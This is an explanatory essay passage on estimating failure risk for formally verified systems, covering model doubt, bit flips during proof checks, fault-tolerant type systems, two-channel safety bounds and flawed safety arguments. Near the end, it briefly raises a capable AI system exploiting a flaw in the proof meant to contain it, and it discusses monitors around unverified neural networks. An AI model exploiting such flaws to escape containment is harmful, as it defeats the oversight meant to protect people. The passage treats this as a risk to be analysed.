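Most of the estimated probability of failure comes from doubt about the model. Making the hardware ten times as reliable would barely change the total, while halving the doubt about the model would nearly halve it. The engineers should therefore spend their next month looking for something the model omits.

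The model term is a judgement, since nobody can count how often models like this are wrong. It can also be far too low. For a claim that seL4 leaks no secrets through timing, the term should be 1 because the model leaves timing out, so the bound gives no assurance.

Unlike the other two terms, the hardware term grows with time and with the number of machines, because each machine has a new chance of an uncorrectable fault every hour. With 1,000 controllers, the chance that at least one suffers such a fault in ten years is about 9 × 10⁻⁵. The model is either right or wrong from the first day, so the one-in-10,000 chance that it is wrong doesn't change with running time or the number of controllers. If it is wrong, though, all 1,000 controllers have the same flaw.

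Converting doubt about the model into an hourly rate is therefore misleading. If the model is wrong, the controller may fail in its first week, whatever period is used to calculate the rate. A one-in-10,000 chance that the model is wrong, spread over 10 years (87,600 hours), becomes 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which nearly meets the aviation limit. Spread over 100 years, the same chance becomes 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and easily meets the limit, although the controller is no safer.

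When a system will be used for a long time, knowing that it probably contains no faults can be more useful than knowing that it rarely fails. Suppose a safety system must respond to a million demands. If it fails on each independently with probability 10⁻⁶, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once. If it has a 99.9% chance of containing no faults, its chance of ever failing is at most 0.1%, even after a billion demands. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives this as one reason to estimate the probability that software is perfect, rather than only how often it fails.

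### Flips during the check

A bit flip while the checker is running can contribute to the proof term. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes an estimate by the mathematician Thomas Hales for a calculation about E8, a symmetrical structure, that took 77 hours and 64 gigabytes of memory. At 1,000 FIT per megabit, Hales expected about 40 soft errors. At about one FIT per megabit, the rate suggested by Google's servers, the expected number would be 0.04. Hales adds that errors increase with running time, so slow and methodical proof assistants are more exposed than faster programs.

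Mathematicians have repeated the E8 calculation about five times with identical results. Random bit flips would hardly ever produce the same wrong answer five times, so the repeats are strong evidence that flips didn't corrupt the result, though they are no evidence against a bug in the program.

The same holds for proofs. The 34-minute check of Mathlib has a 1-in-13,500 chance of a flip. If one flip in 1,000 would make the kernel accept a bad proof, the chance of a false acceptance from this cause is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. A second run on another machine reduces it to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, provided the machines fail independently. But if there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the proof exploits a soundness bug, a second run with the same kernel lowers the total only from 1.07 to 1.00 in a million. Running the official kernel on a second computer would not have stopped the Collatz disproof. The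 second run therefore helps most if it uses both different hardware and a different checker.

The risk of a bit flip arises only once for a design that people check once, as does the risk of a flaw in the model, but it recurs for a system that rewrites itself 1,000 times and checks a proof each time. At 7 × 10⁻⁸ per check, it adds up to 7 × 10⁻⁵. That is 70 times the one-in-a-million risk of a flaw in the kernel, which doesn't add up in the same way because all the checks share one kernel. Checking every rewrite twice would reduce the total risk from flips to about 5 × 10⁻¹².

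### A proof that includes the faults

So far, machine faults have been treated separately from the theorem. Researchers have also included faults in the machine model, so that the proof covers what the program does when they occur.

Perry, Mackey and colleagues (2007), in *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language*, did this for a simple processor. Their model has the usual rules for each instruction, plus rules under which, at any moment, a register may change to any other value. At most one such fault may occur in a run. The program does all its work twice, in what the team calls a green computation and a blue one, which use separate values. To store the number 5 at address 256, it proceeds as follows:

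1. The green computation puts 5 and 256 into two registers and sends the pair to a waiting queue.
2. The blue computation puts 5 and 256 into registers again.
3. A special blue store instruction compares its own pair with the one in the queue. It writes to memory if they match and signals a fault if they don't.

If a particle turns either 5 into a 7, the pairs differ and nothing reaches memory. The hardware has to compare and write in a single instruction, because otherwise a bit could flip after a successful comparison but before the write.

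Compilers can easily undo this protection. A normal optimisation would remove the duplicate computation and reuse the first pair of registers for the blue store. A flip in one of those registers would then corrupt both copies, and the comparison would still succeed. Perry and colleagues therefore designed a type system that labels every value green or blue and rejects any program that mixes them wrongly. By inspecting the finished code, the type checker covers every combination of compiler feature and fault, which testers injecting faults at random would have to try individually.

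The main theorem compares a faulty run with a fault-free run of the same program. Suppose the correct output is 5, 8, 13. If one fault occurs, the program either outputs 5, 8, 13 or signals a fault after outputting a correct beginning, such as 5, 8, but it never outputs 5, 9. The team also proved that the machine never reports a fault when none has occurred. In simulations on an Intel processor, the protected programs took 34% longer on average, less than the expected doubling, because the processor could do much of the extra work in parallel.

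The theorem guarantees detection but not recovery, so something else has to restart the program. Elsman (2007) describes an earlier and more abstract language whose programs recover from faults by tripling every basic operation and taking a majority vote. Perry and colleagues also assume that error-correcting codes protect the memory and the program's instructions, so their fault hypothesis is that memory stays intact and at most one fault strikes the processor during a run.

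A long run can easily violate that hypothesis. Suppose faults occur independently in a processor's registers, once a year on average. A program that runs for ten years without a restart will almost certainly have a second fault. If it restarts afresh every day, the chance of two faults on the same day in ten years is about 1.4%. If it restarts every hour, the chance of two in the same hour is about 0.06%. Restarting more often greatly reduces the hardware term in the bound without changing the proof.

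### A proved probability

Some programs can tolerate an occasional wrong answer, and protecting them from every fault wastes energy. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) presents Rely, a programming language for such programs. A programmer might write the specification 0.99*R(x, y) for a function's result, which means that the probability that the result is correct must be at least 0.99 times the probability that the inputs x and y are both correct. A separate table gives the probability that each kind of hardware operation works.

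One of their examples comes from video compression. The program compares a block of 16 × 16 pixels with 20 earlier blocks and picks the most similar. Each comparison uses 2,564 unreliable operations, and each operation is correct with probability 1 − 10⁻⁷. The chance that they all work is therefore

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^(2,564 × 20) ≈ 0.994885

This is above 0.99, so the program meets its specification. The true reliability is higher, because a faulty run may still pick the right block. The analysis counts only fault-free runs, so there is no need to model what each fault does. For a loop without a fixed limit on repetitions, the analysis has to assume a reliability of zero for any value that unreliable operations keep updating.

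Rely still needs some dependable hardware. The processor must fetch the right instructions, jump to the right places and reliably check that the program stays within its arrays. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that one operation's failure doesn't make the next more likely, which would not hold for a defective core. And 0.995 is modest, since reducing the failure probability of one search to 10⁻⁹ would require each operation's failure probability to be about five million times lower.

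Probabilistic model checking suits systems that fail and recover over time. Engineers describe the system as a Markov chain, a set of states in which each move has a fixed probability that depends only on the current state. A program such as PRISM then calculates the probability of reaching a bad state. For example, three voting processors might each have a 10⁻⁴ probability of failing in any hour, and a failed processor might have a 90% chance of recovering each hour. The table gives the hourly probabilities.

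| From | To all working | To one damaged | To system failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| One damaged | 0.9 | 0.0998 | 0.0002 |

Let aₙ be the chance that the system fails within n hours if all three processors are working now, and bₙ the chance if one is damaged. Both start at zero, and each further hour gives

aₙ₊₁ = 0.9997aₙ + 0.0003bₙ

bₙ₊₁ = 0.9aₙ + 0.0998bₙ + 0.0002

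After two hours, *a* is 6 × 10⁻⁸, and after ten years it is 0.58%. These values depend heavily on the speed of recovery.

| Chance of recovery each hour | Average time to system failure | Chance of failure within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,700 years | 0.58% |
| 1% | 20 years | 39% |
| None | 8,333 hours | Nearly 100% |

Without recovery, the three-processor system runs for less time on average than the 10,000 hours a single processor would. The system fails at its second fault, and three processors together produce faults three times as often as one.

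The first row is also wrong. The chain has no direct route from "all working" to "system failure", but two processors may fail in the same hour, with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Adding that route raises the ten-year figure from 0.58% to 0.84%. A model checker would have calculated 0.58%, because that is the right answer for the chain it received. Putting probabilities inside the proof makes the hardware term explicit, but the model may still be wrong.

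### A component that might be perfect

Nuclear engineers have had to combine doubts in practice. Britain's Sizewell B power station has two systems that can each shut down its reactor alone, so the plant is in danger only if both fail. The primary system is software of about 100,000 lines, and regulators required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

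Engineers can't simply multiply the two failure rates, because the two systems may fail on the same difficult demands, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this when one system is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system is imperfect. They assume pessimistically that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. Then

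P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplication is valid here because the simple system's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Its design either contains a fault or doesn't, and knowing which would not help predict whether the complex system will fail on a given demand.

This works only if somebody knows p_A and p_B, and in practice assessors have to estimate them. Their estimates may be linked. If the complex system fails a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, an assessor should also worry about the simple system, which may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for all such common causes and assume that both systems fail if one is present. The bound becomes

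C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates once common causes are set aside. With C at 10⁻⁵, P_A at 10⁻³ and P_B at 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If much better engineering reduced both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends that nobody claim less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, so in that industry the total can't go lower.

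A machine-checked proof helps to justify a small P_B, and Littlewood and Rushby think values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for thoroughly analysed software. They don't equate a valid proof with perfection, because the specification may be wrong. They also admit that nobody had experience estimating such probabilities, so their range is an informed opinion. It falls well short of the certainty that people often associate with proof.

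They also report a result that doesn't require an estimate of C. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15% whether or not they are linked, for the same reason that the terms in the failure bound do.

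The verified monitor around an unverified neural network has a similar structure. If the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one uncaught dangerous command in 100,000 hours, plus any that result from common-cause failures. Engineers have to count separately the risk, noted by Littlewood and Rushby, that a second system will cause harm by acting when it shouldn't, for instance by shutting down a reactor that is running safely.

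### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, generalise the point to any scientific estimate of a very small risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for the estimate is sound. A safety report gives the probability of X if A is true, but a reader wants the probability of X, which is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

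Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The total is then about 1,000 times what the report calculated. If the catastrophe happened, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

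Almost any doubt about an estimate of one in a billion raises the figure, because there is hardly any room below it. With a moderate estimate, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Even somebody who thinks the argument is 90% likely to be wrong should revise one in a billion to about one in ten million.

They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For calculations, they consider one mistake in 1,000 simple steps a reasonable guess, partly because hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Machine checking removes most of these mistakes, but it doesn't find errors in the theory or the model. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that turned out to supply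 most of the energy. Checking their calculations with a proof assistant would not have revealed the omission.

The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, also rested on a flawed model. One analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The argument used the Earth's survival of natural collisions as evidence of safety, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year.

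A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Gwern collects many cases from mathematics, where this seems to be the usual outcome. When an editor spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, all but one could be repaired without major changes to the theorems. The failure bound counts every wrong model as a failure, whereas the formula of Ord and colleagues multiplies the chance of a flaw by the chance that the flaw does harm. If only one wrong model in 100 led to failure, the model term in the ten-year budget would fall from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, which is still more than ten times the hardware term.

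The numbers in these examples are uncertain. Ord and colleagues base their rate of flawed arguments partly on retractions of biomedical papers, which are little guide to machine-checked proofs. Some tiny probabilities can still be justified. People can run lotteries, for example, because long experience has tested the model behind the odds. But for a new system, a calculation that gives 10⁻¹² is not enough reason on its own to quote that figure.

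Ord and colleagues recommend a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. There are three arguments that another accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would not create a dangerous black hole. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, the black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that is wrong too, the long lives of dense stars show that the black hole would grow too slowly to matter. Engineers can do the same by adding a monitor or a physical limit that still works if the model behind the main proof is wrong.

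### Shared designs, storms and attackers

Every small number above comes from multiplying probabilities, so it depends on faults in different parts being unconnected. Designs often connect them without anybody noticing. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever was healthier. The selected one had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A third computer independently monitored for low fuel, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

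The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy, which affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning system. Multiplying the three computers' failure rates would have given a tiny number and missed the danger. Proving that each computer met its requirements would have missed it too, so Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties of the whole aircraft, such as how much fuel is in each tank.

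Solar storms link faults more weakly. Particles still strike at random during a storm, but they strike every machine in the affected region more often. If the rate of single flips rises tenfold, the rate of double flips in one word rises a hundredfold. Ten hours a year at that rate would add only about 11% to the year's double flips, but the extra flips would all fall in those hours, when backup machines are also at greater risk. Engineers can allow for this by using the storm rate throughout the calculation. In the ten-year budget, a hundredfold increase in uncorrectable faults would raise the hardware term to 9 × 10⁻⁶, still well below the doubt about the model.

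No such margin works against an attacker who uses Rowhammer to flip chosen bits. The failure bound remains true, but its hardware term may be close to 1. A useful fault hypothesis has to limit what the attacker can reach rather than how often faults occur. One example is that nobody can write to more than one of three copies kept in different buildings and guarded by different people. Estimating the probability that this holds requires judgement about locks, passwords and people.

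An attacker also raises the risk given by Ord and colleagues' formula. In their example, a flawed argument has only a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, but an attacker who finds and exploits the flaw pushes that chance towards 1. The overall risk then rises from one in a million towards one in 1,000, which is the probability that the argument is wrong. The same applies if the attacker is a capable AI system and the flaw is in the proof meant to contain it.
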